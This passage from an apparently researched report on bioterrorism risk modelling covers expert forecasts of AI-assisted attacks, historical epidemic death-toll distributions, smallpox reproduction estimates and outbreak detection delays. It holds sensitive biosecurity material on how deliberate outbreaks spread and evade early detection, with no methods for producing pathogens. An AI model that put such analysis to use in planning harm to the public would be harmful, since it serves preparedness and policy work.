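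Respondents asked about a much more capable AI system may expect it to speed up vaccine development as well, and so give a lower estimate than those who consider only the attacker. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore net of whatever help for defenders each respondent assumed.

An outbreak could meet the follow-up survey's damage threshold even if the response saved many lives, because closing businesses and schools early might keep deaths below 100,000 but cost more than $1 trillion. Asking separately about releases, deaths and economic losses would avoid this problem, but it would make the survey longer and each answer harder to give.

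### Whether the forecasts can be trusted

People who forecast epidemic terrorism have little chance to learn from their mistakes because they get almost no feedback, unlike weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained. It would take about 250 years without a large human-caused epidemic for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to one. In 2005, experts surveyed by the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack occurred, that single outcome could not have shown whether 50% was a good estimate.

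Organisers can test forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner, but the results so far are not encouraging. AI matched the virologists on a written test years earlier than respondents expected, but then helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected. Because these errors are in opposite directions, there is no simple way to correct for them. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, and Williams thinks it is still unclear whether their skill carries over to longer-term ones.

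Asking more specialists helps less than it seems to, because they read the same few case histories and reports. Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey to inform his estimates of laboratory success, willingness to try and take-off. He then checked one of his results against the same survey, and the institute picked his five superforecasters from its best respondents. Some of the agreement between his model and the survey therefore comes from counting the same opinions twice.

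Recruitment can also bias a whole group's forecasts in one direction. The 2025 study drew some of its specialists from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already consider the subject important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with sensitivity to wording and anchoring on a number respondents have already seen. Questioning the same panel repeatedly shows whether individuals change their minds when new evidence arrives, but it can't correct for how the panel was selected.

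Some researchers have asked language models to answer as if they were experts, which is much cheaper. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that such models can produce coherent and plausible estimates for cyber risks, but that how to check them against reality remains unsolved. Human estimates are an uncertain standard too, because groups of experts disagree. Language models also learn from experts' published work, so their answers are unlikely to be an independent check on what the experts say.

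Conditional questions are hard even for careful respondents, who have to imagine a series of unfamiliar scenarios and keep their answers consistent. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

A median can also hide two opposed camps. Suppose six of 11 respondents say 1% and five say 0.01%. The median is 1%, but it drops to 0.01% if just one of the six switches. The gap was even wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%. A median published alone leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in experts'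 forecasts about AI.

### The case for explicit numbers

Policymakers have to decide how much to spend on preventing biological attacks with or without a probability estimate. A report that calls the threat "serious and growing" also relies on judgement, but its readers can't tell how likely the writer thinks an attack is. A respondent who puts the risk at 0.005% and one who puts it at 1% might both accept that phrase, although the second estimate is 200 times the first. Righetti cites a complaint that much writing on terrorism consists of "rather vague and imprecise predictions", which nobody can check afterwards.

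Numerical forecasts have already let researchers find errors that they might have missed in verbal ones. Participants in the 2025 study gave dates for AI's progress, and most were wrong by at least five years. Forecasters gave percentages for the trial, so Parry and colleagues could show that people who thought AI would help novices a great deal had overestimated its effect, and could measure how much they changed their minds. A specialist who had said only that AI "may lower barriers" could have claimed to be right under almost any result.

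Explicit estimates, unlike verbal warnings, also let other researchers test how much a disagreement matters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the 2022 tournament's forecasts into yearly pandemic risks for an economic model. The conversion has to account for the chance that human extinction or a transformation of society by AI would make later years irrelevant. The superforecasters put the chance of such a transformation at 2.75%, and specialists in AI put it at 25%. Readers who disagree with either figure can replace it and recalculate.

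This defence is weakest when the median circulates without the range of answers and the reasons for them. It also works only for disagreements that the questions distinguish. The 0.3% in the 2025 study estimates the size of the risk, but not how much of it a faster or better response to an outbreak could remove.

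## What past outbreaks say about spread and death tolls

Threat modellers have no deliberate epidemic to learn from, so they base their death tolls on natural ones. Righetti considers these a suitable substitute with plenty of data. The data go back centuries, but a handful of enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths, so how a modeller treats them can change the average tenfold. Every recorded toll reflects the medicine, immunity and quarantines of its time as well as the microbe.

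### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a record of 476 epidemics from 1600 to the present. They calculated each epidemic's intensity by dividing the number of deaths by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. They estimate that the influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed 32 million people, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

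To find the pattern of sizes, they used the 395 epidemics up to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out epidemics that were still going on, such as HIV, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. It was often too hard to tell what had ended the later ones, so they dropped everything after 1945. The sizes closely follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians use for rare extremes. Among epidemics above a small threshold, the share with an intensity of at least *i* deaths per thousand people per year is:

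(1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

At today's population of eight billion, the threshold is 8,000 deaths a year, close to the 10,000-death minimum for an epidemic in Righetti's model. The formula implies that half of the epidemics above the threshold would kill fewer than about 114,000 people a year, and that about 7% would be at least as intense as COVID-19 was in its first 72 weeks.

The same record is a poor guide to how likely an outbreak is to grow large, because chroniclers mostly wrote down outbreaks that had already killed enough people to attract notice. Many small ones must have gone unrecorded. Marani and colleagues place 62% of the 395 epidemics below the threshold, but the true chance of an outbreak growing large is lower than the remaining 38%, by an unknown amount.

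Marani and colleagues calculate separately how often epidemics occur. From the number between 2000 and 2019, they estimate that one as intense as COVID-19 now occurs about every 129 years, and one like the 1918 flu about every 880. They originally published 59 and 400 years, but a 2023 correction cut the frequencies by more than half. The paper's summary box still gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The corrected figure is 17%, and it refers to an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 had been, over a 100-year life.

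The correction matters little for a model of bioterrorism, which replaces the natural frequency of outbreaks with an estimated rate of attacks and keeps only the curve of their sizes, which did not change. COVID-19's place on that curve is uncertain, though, because the 129-year figure is based on recorded deaths of about 2.5 million a year. Righetti puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at 20 million over three years, which would make it more than two and a half times as intense. Under the formula, an event of that intensity would be about half as common.

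### Why the largest epidemics decide the average

Epidemic sizes have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that one very large epidemic can greatly change the average. Adult heights have a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else and one more person hardly changes the average height of a crowd. In the upper part of Marani's curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as many deaths to the average as the step before. The table applies the formula to eight billion people.

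| Deaths in a year | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 47% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 40% | 130,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 11% | 320,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.2% | 630,000 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.4% | 1.2 million |

The average is about 480,000 deaths a year if a model excludes everything above 10 million deaths a year. It rises to 1.1 million if the limit is 100 million, and to 2.3 million if the limit is a billion. The bottom row of the table therefore contributes more to the average than all the other rows combined. On Marani's estimate, even the 1918 influenza, scaled up to today's population, would fall in the row above it.

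The epidemics people remember also don't help much in choosing a curve. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, calibrated two curves to the same expected deaths from severe influenza in the United States, one with a heavy tail and one that falls off exponentially. A pandemic like that of 1918 would occur about once every 175 years on the heavy-tailed curve and once every 150 on the exponential one. But a pandemic that might kill 100 million people worldwide would occur about once in 875 years on the heavy-tailed curve and once in 27 million years on the exponential one.

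### From the record to a threat model

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, needed an average to work out how much vaccine capacity was worth building in advance. They kept Marani's curve but capped it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, treating any larger epidemic as if it were that size. The cap comes from the highest credible estimate of deaths in the 1918 pandemic, 100 million. They describe it as conservative, although in a population of eight billion it allows 142 million deaths a year.

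With that cap, the formula gives an average of about 1.8 million deaths a year. Halving the cap lowers the average to 1.5 million, doubling it gives 2.3 million, and removing it gives 6.2 million. Glennerster and colleagues tested their own estimates with the same three alternatives, which is sensible because the results depend heavily on events that nobody has observed.

Fan and colleagues count only influenza pandemics. They list seven since 1700 with substantial deaths. Six of these killed between 3 and 8 people in every 10,000, and the 1918 pandemic killed between 110 and 270. For the present, they assume a 2% chance each year of a moderately severe pandemic that kills 2.5 people in 10,000, and a 1.6% chance of a severe one that kills 58. On these assumptions, an average pandemic would kill about 20 million people at the 2015 world population. Expected deaths come to 720,000 a year, about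 94% of them from severe pandemics.

The 1.6% comes from a commercial model built for insurers, because the historical list is too short to estimate it from. At that rate, about five severe pandemics should have occurred in three centuries, but the list contains one. The rate isn't absurd, because the record is incomplete and COVID-19 is probably a second severe pandemic. But the figure of 20 million depends more on the insurers' model than on past outbreaks.

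All of these figures also depend on the assumption that a disease would kill the same share of humanity now as it did then. The influenza of 1729 killed about 400,000 people, which scales to 4.4 million today. This scaling is reasonable for a pandemic that spread worldwide, but less so for an epidemic confined to one region, because that region's share of the world's population may have changed since.

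Righetti compared the three studies by average deaths per epidemic. Marani's and Glennerster's averages are deaths per year, so he converted them by assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. Assuming three years would raise their totals by half. Fan's average of 20 million is far higher than the rest, largely because it covers only pandemics, while the other two studies include epidemics that kill tens of thousands. Most of the other averages in his comparison are between about 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. They fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excludes events with more than 100 million deaths.

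His six-part model puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% today. If an epidemic kills 0.4 million people on average, that gives 600 expected deaths a year, and if it kills 4.5 million, 6,750. The second figure is about 11 times the first, a larger difference than the sevenfold increase he attributes to AI. The death toll doesn't affect that sevenfold ratio, but a government comparing bioterrorism with other dangers also needs the number of deaths.

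He settled on 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He warned reviewers in his instructions that a probability distribution of this kind has a mean of 2.7 million, but only 1.7 million if death tolls above 10 million are excluded. Epidemics that kill more than 10 million people account for 5% of the probability and about two fifths of the expected deaths.

### Whether the average can be trusted

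Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, advise against using expected averages to manage this kind of risk. They studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and found that the distribution of deaths has a tail so heavy that, taken literally, its average is infinite. The exponent in Marani's formula implies the same. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so Cirillo and Taleb used a transformation that respects this limit.

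The limit makes the average finite, but a single epidemic can still change it greatly. Suppose 182 past epidemics had killed an average of 500,000 people each. One more that killed 100 million would raise the average to just over a million, so researchers using the same method a year before and a year after it would get very different answers. Taleb (2020) argues that a single-number forecast in such a field is mistaken even when it comes true, because the risk comes from rare extremes and ordinary years are mostly noise.

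Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found the evidence inconclusive. A power law might be right, but a lognormal curve, which has a finite average, could explain the data equally well. Reviewers of Righetti's model saw a lognormal curve by default. Corral's objection weakens the claim that no average exists, but the average is still imprecise, since the drop from 2.7 million to 1.7 million also comes from a lognormal curve. Modellers can deal with this by publishing results for several upper limits, along with the chance of exceeding particular death tolls.

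### Counting the response twice

A recorded death toll already reflects the response to the outbreak. Suppose an outbreak killed two million people, and quarantine and medical care prevented another two million deaths. Without any response, four million would have died. A better-prepared society that prevented three quarters of those deaths would lose one million people. A modeller who instead took 75% off the recorded two million would get 500,000, which is too low because it counts the effect of the earlier response twice.

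Avoiding this mistake requires an estimate of what past responses achieved, and there are hardly any such estimates for most of the record. For COVID-19, Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which unconstrained spread would have caused up to eight times as many deaths in some countries. If that multiple applied worldwide, 2.5 million deaths a year would have been about 20 million. This is a high estimate, because eight is the top of the range for only some countries.

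How much of society's response a death toll already reflects depends on where the modeller got the toll. Marani's team chose epidemics that vaccines and effective treatments had not ended, so that the sizes of the epidemics would reflect the properties of the disease. But towns were isolating the sick long before 1945, and survivors of one epidemic were often immune to the next. The curve therefore includes the effects of quarantine and natural immunity, but little of the effect of modern medicine. A modeller could reasonably lower the toll to account for a vaccine, but should be wary of lowering it again for quarantine.

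Glennerster and colleagues account for medical progress through the number of epidemics. Only seven of the 20 most recent years in their data had a detectable epidemic, a historically low rate that they attribute partly to antibiotics and better hospitals. A bioterrorism model that uses their epidemic sizes but not that rate therefore leaves out the effect of medical progress. Righetti describes Glennerster and colleagues' adjustment as using only modern data, but the pattern of sizes still comes from epidemics between 1600 and 1945.

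Fan's severe scenario is different because it is based on the insurers' model, which describes today's world. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate from that model that a pandemic like 1918's would now kill between 21 and 33 million people. Applying the death rates of 1918 to the 2015 population would give between 81 and 198 million. The model's estimate is lower by roughly three quarters or more because it already accounts for better medicine and other changes since 1918. Reducing it further for modern hospitals would count some of the same avoided deaths twice.

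The 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's model also reflect a modern response. He describes the range as running from Ebola to an outbreak slightly smaller than COVID-19, and governments fought both diseases hard. The lower end, 100,000, is well above the 11,300 deaths that the World Health Organization counted in the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. He also accounts for quarantine separately, in the take-off step. Anyone adding response capacity to the model as a separate factor would first have to remove its effects from both the death toll and the take-off step.

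A world average can also hide large differences between places. Fan's team assumes that a severe pandemic would kill people in low-income countries at ten times the rate in high-income ones, based on the 1918 pandemic, in which India suffered a major share of the deaths. But China's death rate that year was low, probably because the disease killed a smaller share of the people who caught it. A country's income is therefore not a reliable guide to its death rate.

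### An attacker's epidemic and nature's

There are good reasons to expect a deliberate epidemic to be worse than a natural one. An attacker is trying to cause harm and may choose a disease to which few people are immune, which Righetti thinks makes the mildest outcomes less likely. A deliberate outbreak may also begin with many infections instead of one. An outbreak that starts with 3,000 infections has skipped more than eleven doublings, so the authorities lose the time those doublings would have taken.

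Epidemics started by attackers could be milder than past natural pandemics. Because the work is difficult, attackers may choose the pathogen that is easiest to make rather than the most severe, and may make it badly. Animal viruses often infect people, but only the rare ones that spread well between people enter the historical record, and a virus from a laboratory has not gone through that selection. One of Righetti's reviewers also pointed out that accidental releases have usually spread very little.

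Much of this second argument concerns whether an epidemic starts at all. In Righetti's model, the death toll applies only to outbreaks that have already killed 10,000 people, so an earlier step already accounts for most technical failures. Lowering the toll for them would be another kind of double counting. A lower toll would still be justified if even successful attackers produce less severe diseases than the worst natural ones. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey apparently expected this. They gave human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths a much lower chance than Marani's data imply, and specialists were especially doubtful. Righetti suggests that a virus that deadly may be far harder to design on purpose, although respondents may also have expected modern medicine to prevent tolls on that scale.

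Each argument would change the average from Marani's curve, which is 2.3 million deaths a year when epidemics of up to a billion deaths a year are included. If attackers never caused the mildest epidemics, those below 100,000 deaths, the average would rise to 4.3 million. If they never caused epidemics above 100 million deaths, it would fall to 1.1 million. If both were true, it would be about 2.1 million. A natural average may therefore be a fair guide to a deliberate epidemic even if both arguments are right, but only if two large errors cancel, and nobody has the data to show that they do.

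### The smallpox models after 2001

Estimates of how fast smallpox would spread in an attack depend heavily on which past outbreaks they are based on. Doctors eradicated the disease by 1980 and routine vaccination stopped, so few people now have any immunity. In 2001, three groups of American and British specialists used historical outbreaks to estimate the speed of spread, and their figures differed by a factor of three.

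In June of that year, American policy institutes ran Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials played the president and his advisers during a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that 3,000 people were infected at the start and that each patient infected ten others. They based the second assumption on outbreaks that travellers had started in Europe in the decades before eradication, choosing those they considered most similar to their scenario. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players soon ran short. The projections reached three million cases and a million deaths, and the organisers concluded that the United States needed far more vaccine.

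Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, two British researchers, published a lower estimate of the reproduction number in *Nature* that December, between 3.5 and 6. They noted that earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to more than 20, often because people had ignored immunity and living conditions. They examined isolated communities before the twentieth century, where almost nobody was immune, and 30 later outbreaks in Europe, where about half the population was. A patient who infects 2.5 people when half of their contacts are immune would infect about five if nobody were immune. Their estimate accounts for this and for heavy early spread in hospitals. Cases would still rise quickly before anyone intervened, so the timing of the first measures was a central concern.

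Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also reviewed past outbreaks and found that, in most of them, each patient infected fewer than two others on average. They used three to be more cautious, and assumed 100 initial infections. In their model, combining patient isolation with vaccination could stop the outbreak, and a stockpile of 40 million doses should be enough.

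The table applies each reproduction number to Dark Winter's 3,000 initial infections and assumes no control measures. The last column shows the share of infections that controls must prevent before an outbreak shrinks, which is 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number.

| | People infected by each patient | New cases three rounds later | Spread that controls must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | 10 | 3 million | Over 90% |
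| Gani and Leach | 3.5 to 6 | 129,000 to 648,000 | Over 71% to 83% |
| Meltzer and colleagues | 3 | 81,000 | Over 67% |

Both ways of estimating spread from past outbreaks have a weakness. The outbreaks behind Dark Winter's figure began unusually fast and slowed once doctors recognised the disease. In Yugoslavia in 1972, one returning pilgrim infected 11 people, but the outbreak ended at 175 cases after the authorities had vaccinated about 18 million people. A model that applies the early rate to every later round of infection leaves out most of this slowdown. An average over whole outbreaks can be too low, because it includes weeks when doctors were already isolating patients, in populations where many people were immune. A model that starts from such an average and then adds isolation counts some of the isolation twice. Meltzer's team raised the figure to three, which compensates for this,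 but the size of the increase was a judgement.

Gani and Leach came closest to separating how readily the disease spreads from the circumstances of each outbreak, because they estimated immunity and looked at spread before controls began. Their method also needs the most information, including the level of immunity in a European city 50 years earlier, which is an estimate.

Forty million doses of smallpox vaccine would have covered about one American in seven, which suits a plan to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. If each patient infects ten others, that plan has to prevent nine infections in ten to keep the outbreak from growing, and vaccinating whole cities looks safer. After the anthrax letters, the US government ordered enough vaccine for everyone in the country. This was expensive, but officials did not have to decide in advance which interpretation of past outbreaks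 was right.

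## How detection speed changes the outcome

Gani and Leach paid close attention to the timing of the first smallpox controls because an outbreak keeps multiplying until somebody acts. While growth is unchecked:

infections after a delay = infections before it × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If infections double every five days, a two-week delay in detection allows 2.8 doublings, so an outbreak of 100 infections grows to about 700 (2^2.8 ≈ 7). The same delay does far more damage when a disease spreads faster.

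| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times | 645 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 20 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

The formula fails early and late in an outbreak. At the start, there are so few infections that chance matters more than averages, and many outbreaks die out on their own. Later, growth slows as people avoid one another, officials impose controls, or enough people recover and become immune.

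How much a detection delay increases deaths depends on how well controls work. Suppose a two-week delay means that controls begin at 700 infections instead of 100. If controls cut the reproduction number to 0.5, the outbreak roughly doubles before it dies out, reaching about 1,400 infections instead of 200, so the sevenfold difference remains. If 700 cases are more than the contact tracers can handle, the difference grows. But if controls never bring the reproduction number below one and the disease eventually reaches most of the population, the delay mainly makes the epidemic happen two weeks earlier.

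### Where the time goes

Between the first infection and the first control measure, a patient has to see a doctor, a laboratory has to recognise the disease, someone has to tell the health authorities, and the authorities have to act. While the outbreak grows at a steady rate, a day lost at any of these steps does the same damage.

In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of the delay came before a laboratory recognised the disease. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May, but genetic sequencing suggests it started in February, according to the Associated Press' *WHO says Congo’s Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). The exact start is still debated, as allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) notes. *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*, by Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew, dates the first confirmed death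 to 20 April. If the outbreak began in mid-February, about nine weeks passed before that death and another three and a half before a laboratory identified the virus, which happened on the same day as the declaration.

Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Laboratories then tested for the more common type of Ebola virus, and the tests gave false negatives because the rarer Bundibugyo type had caused this outbreak. Meanwhile, a single event on 5 May, possibly a funeral, spread the virus widely.

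When the outbreak came to light, researchers at Imperial College London and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there had probably been more than 800 cases, and perhaps 1,000. Growth from one infection in mid-February to 800 by 20 May implies a doubling time of about ten days. At that rate, there would have been about 115 cases if the outbreak had been detected four weeks earlier. This figure is rough, because the event on 5 May may account for much of the growth.

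The formula badly overestimates growth later in the same outbreak. At a ten-day doubling time, cases should rise sevenfold in four weeks. There were 4,200 confirmed cases in early August, and Axadle's *Ebola Outbreak in DR Congo May Have Gone Undetected for Months* reports more than 6,700 by 7 September, about 1.6 times as many. A shortage of testing may explain some of the difference, but growth had clearly slowed.

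Like the 2026 outbreak, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 went unrecognised for about three months, from its first patient's illness in December 2013 to the declaration in March 2014. The West African epidemic took about eight months to reach 1,000 deaths, whereas the 2026 outbreak had killed more than 1,900 people within about six months of its estimated start. The length of a delay therefore predicts deaths poorly unless one also accounts for the speed of spread and the quality of the response.

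Doctors first reported a cluster of COVID-19 pneumonia cases to health authorities in Wuhan on 29 December 2019. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 3,400 people had caught the virus by then, or 0.03% of a city of 11 million. The paper's figures imply a doubling time of about five days. At that rate, one infection would grow to 3,400 in about two months. In practice it probably took less time, because outbreaks that survive their first few infections have usually, by chance, spread faster than average at the start.

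Liu and colleagues had no such estimate for the 2022 mpox outbreak, so they modelled the number of infections at detection by assuming that existing systems catch cases two thirds as often as systematic hospital testing would. They chose that fraction to fit COVID-19 in Wuhan, so their mpox result isn't independent evidence of how long detection takes.

### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, public health specialists proposed a standard for measuring these delays. It calls for health systems to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. The actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and starting treatment and protection in health facilities. If a health system met each target on the last permitted day, the outbreak would have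 15 days to grow, enough for three doublings at a doubling time of five days.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* applied it to every event that met Thailand's criteria for a national health threat between January 2024 and June 2025.

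| Target | Five countries, 2018–22 (41 events) | Thailand, 2024–25 (1,435 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within seven days | 54% | 85% |
| Reported within one day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within seven days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns do not compare countries fairly. Thailand assessed all of its qualifying events, while officials in the other five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, then assessed their own performance.

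In the five countries, the median times were six days to detect an event, zero days to report it and eight days to complete the response. These add up to 14 days, the same as the delay in the sevenfold example. But times varied widely, and one outbreak of a vaccine-preventable disease took 157 days to detect. If infections had doubled every five days for 157 days, one infection would have become nearly three billion, so that disease must have spread far more slowly.

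The most common reason for late detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, as happened in Congo. Bochner and colleagues found that 61% of the obstacles to detection were in communities and health facilities. Obstacles to reporting and response were most common in district and regional offices.

Modellers should be careful with the short median detection time. For diseases that do not normally occur in a country, the delay is measured from when the first linked patient develops symptoms. If investigators never find the earlier patients, the measured delay is shorter than the real one. The six respiratory outbreaks had a median of four days, but all were COVID-19 or influenza A, which doctors already had reason to look for.

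### How monitoring systems raise an alarm

Most warnings of outbreaks come from clinics. Doctors and laboratories must by law report certain diagnoses, and in the United States computers also search emergency department records for unusual numbers of patients with similar symptoms. These searches detect an outbreak only after enough people have become ill and sought care. COVID-19 reached the country during flu season, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first patients went unnoticed among people with flu.

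Liu and colleagues give a short formula for the average number of infections by the time a system raises an alarm:

infections at the alarm ≈ d × R0^g ÷ p

Here *d* is the number of detected cases needed to trigger the alarm, *p* is the chance of detecting any one infected person, and *g* is the delay between infection and test result, counted in rounds of infection. Suppose 3% of infected people go to hospital, five positive patients trigger the alarm, results arrive two rounds after infection, and R0 is 2.5. The alarm then comes at about 1,040 infections. Doubling the share of infected people detected would halve that number, and shortening the delay by one round would divide it by 2.5.

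They used a simulation of the same process to test whether better systems would have caught COVID-19 sooner in Wuhan. When the simulated hospitals routinely tested patients with severe symptoms for whole families of viruses, detection came after an average of 2,300 infections instead of 3,400, only three days earlier. The difference is statistically significant, but results varied widely across the 100 simulations, so in a single real outbreak, detection could easily have come later with the testing than without it.

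Wastewater monitoring can detect a virus without anyone seeing a doctor. Infected people shed the virus's genetic material into the sewers, often before they feel ill, and laboratories test samples from treatment plants. Most programmes use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so staff have to decide beforehand which viruses to look for. In the Wuhan simulation, wastewater testing detected the outbreak later than doctors actually did, at 4,600 infections, or 0.7% of the 650,000 people assumed to share a treatment plant.

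Supporters of wastewater monitoring often give a more favourable figure. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, citing a 2020 study, write that the virus appeared in sewage four to seven days before a surge in clinical cases. Liu and colleagues cite the same study for a lead of only one to four days over hospital admissions. Both figures measure the lead over a rise in cases of a known disease, so they don't show that sewage would reveal a new disease before hospitals did.

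The size of the area matters because detection in sewage depends on the share of people infected, while detection in hospitals depends on the number. If sewage testing still raised the alarm when 0.7% of people were infected, it would take only about 200 infections in an area of 30,000 people, the median population served by a treatment plant worldwide. Liu and colleagues calculate that in any area with fewer than 480,000 people, wastewater testing would have detected the outbreak before Wuhan's doctors did. But a city of 11 million would need more than 350 plants of the median size, and the early warning would come only if the outbreak began near a monitored plant.

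The best system also depends on the disease. Hospital testing works well for Ebola, which puts most patients in hospital, and wastewater testing works better for polio, which usually causes no symptoms. In the simulations, wastewater testing caught polio outbreaks at about half the size they would otherwise have reached. Testing sick air travellers rarely helped, because few people fly while ill.

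The United States spent about $500 million on its national wastewater monitoring system between 2021 and 2024, and the system covers about 47% of the population. Most of that coverage comes from large city plants. Extending it to small towns would cost more per person.

Untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing does not require choosing viruses in advance. A machine reads millions or billions of random fragments of genetic material from a sample, and software compares them with known organisms. A virus is hard to find this way in sewage because nearly all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mostly bacteria. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data with local infection rates in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. When 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion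 fragments came from the virus, depending on which earlier study supplied the samples.

They then estimated the annual cost, at a single site, of collecting 100 fragments of a virus before it had infected a given share of the population. The ranges come from differences between the earlier studies.

| Type of virus and method | Alarm by 1% infected | Alarm by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
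| COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, enriched sample | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak when they reach 0.01% of the population instead of 1% gains about 33 days, far more than the three-day gain from hospital testing in Wuhan. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, the most favourable estimates put the cost of this sensitivity at about $1.8 million per site per year. A hundred such sites would cost about $200 million a year. Under the least favourable estimate, even one site would be unaffordable.

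The enriched samples cost much less because laboratories first isolate genetic material from about 40 known respiratory viruses. This helps detect those viruses, but the method could be less sensitive to an unexpected one. The saving is therefore least certain for the new diseases that untargeted sequencing is meant to find.

*Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit in using untargeted sequencing routinely. Sequencing about 300 million pairs of fragments per sample could usually show only that a virus was present, which PCR does for much less money. This criticism is fair for known viruses, but PCR can't detect a virus that nobody has chosen to test for.

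A nasal swab is a good place to find a respiratory virus, but unlike a sewage sample, it comes from only one person. Detection therefore depends on how many people are swabbed, as the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* explains. If one person in 10,000 is shedding a virus, a laboratory needs about 30,000 random swabs for a 95% chance of including at least one person who is shedding it.

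### Whether an attack would take as long to notice

Natural outbreaks often begin with one patient in a place with few doctors. The 2026 Ebola outbreak began in a remote part of Congo after years of rebel conflict. Doctors in a wealthy city might recognise an unusual disease much sooner, particularly if many patients arrived in the same week, so the three months it took to detect the outbreak in Congo could be a poor guide to an attack elsewhere.

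However, an outbreak detected earlier can still be larger when it is detected. In the hospital example above, an outbreak that starts with one infection sets off the alarm after seven or eight rounds, at about 1,040 infections. If it starts with 3,000 infections, as in Dark Winter, about 90 of the first people infected go to hospital, which is more than enough to trigger the alarm. The results still take two rounds to arrive, and by then infections have reached about 19,000. The alarm comes five or six rounds earlier, but the outbreak is 18 times as large. A threat model should therefore estimate the formula's inputs for the event in question and include the number of people infected at the start, rather than copy the delay or the number of infections from a natural outbreak.

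Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are less hopeful that symptoms would give a timely warning of a deliberate outbreak, because clinics and laboratories mainly look for diseases they know. The outbreak in Congo and the first weeks of COVID-19 support this view. In both cases, patients had already seen doctors, who mistook the disease for a common one. Good hospitals shorten the delay only if someone there thinks to order the right test.

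The United States also has BioWatch, a system built to detect attacks. It began in 2003 and uses about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas. Laboratories need 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures an agent to decide whether there is a public health threat. This is much faster than clinical reporting, but BioWatch is designed to detect airborne releases and played no part in detecting COVID-19. Efforts to control an outbreak can start before anyone proves it was deliberate, so the year that investigators needed to prove this in Oregon does not count as a detection delay.

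### Whether officials use the warning

Early warning saves lives only if it leads to earlier action. The United States and South Korea both found their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. South Korea let public and private laboratories test patients almost at once and was soon running about 20,000 tests a day. American regulators did not let most laboratories use their own tests until late February, even though the only authorised test was giving invalid results. South Korea contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. The countries differed in other ways too, but later detection can't explain their different outcomes.

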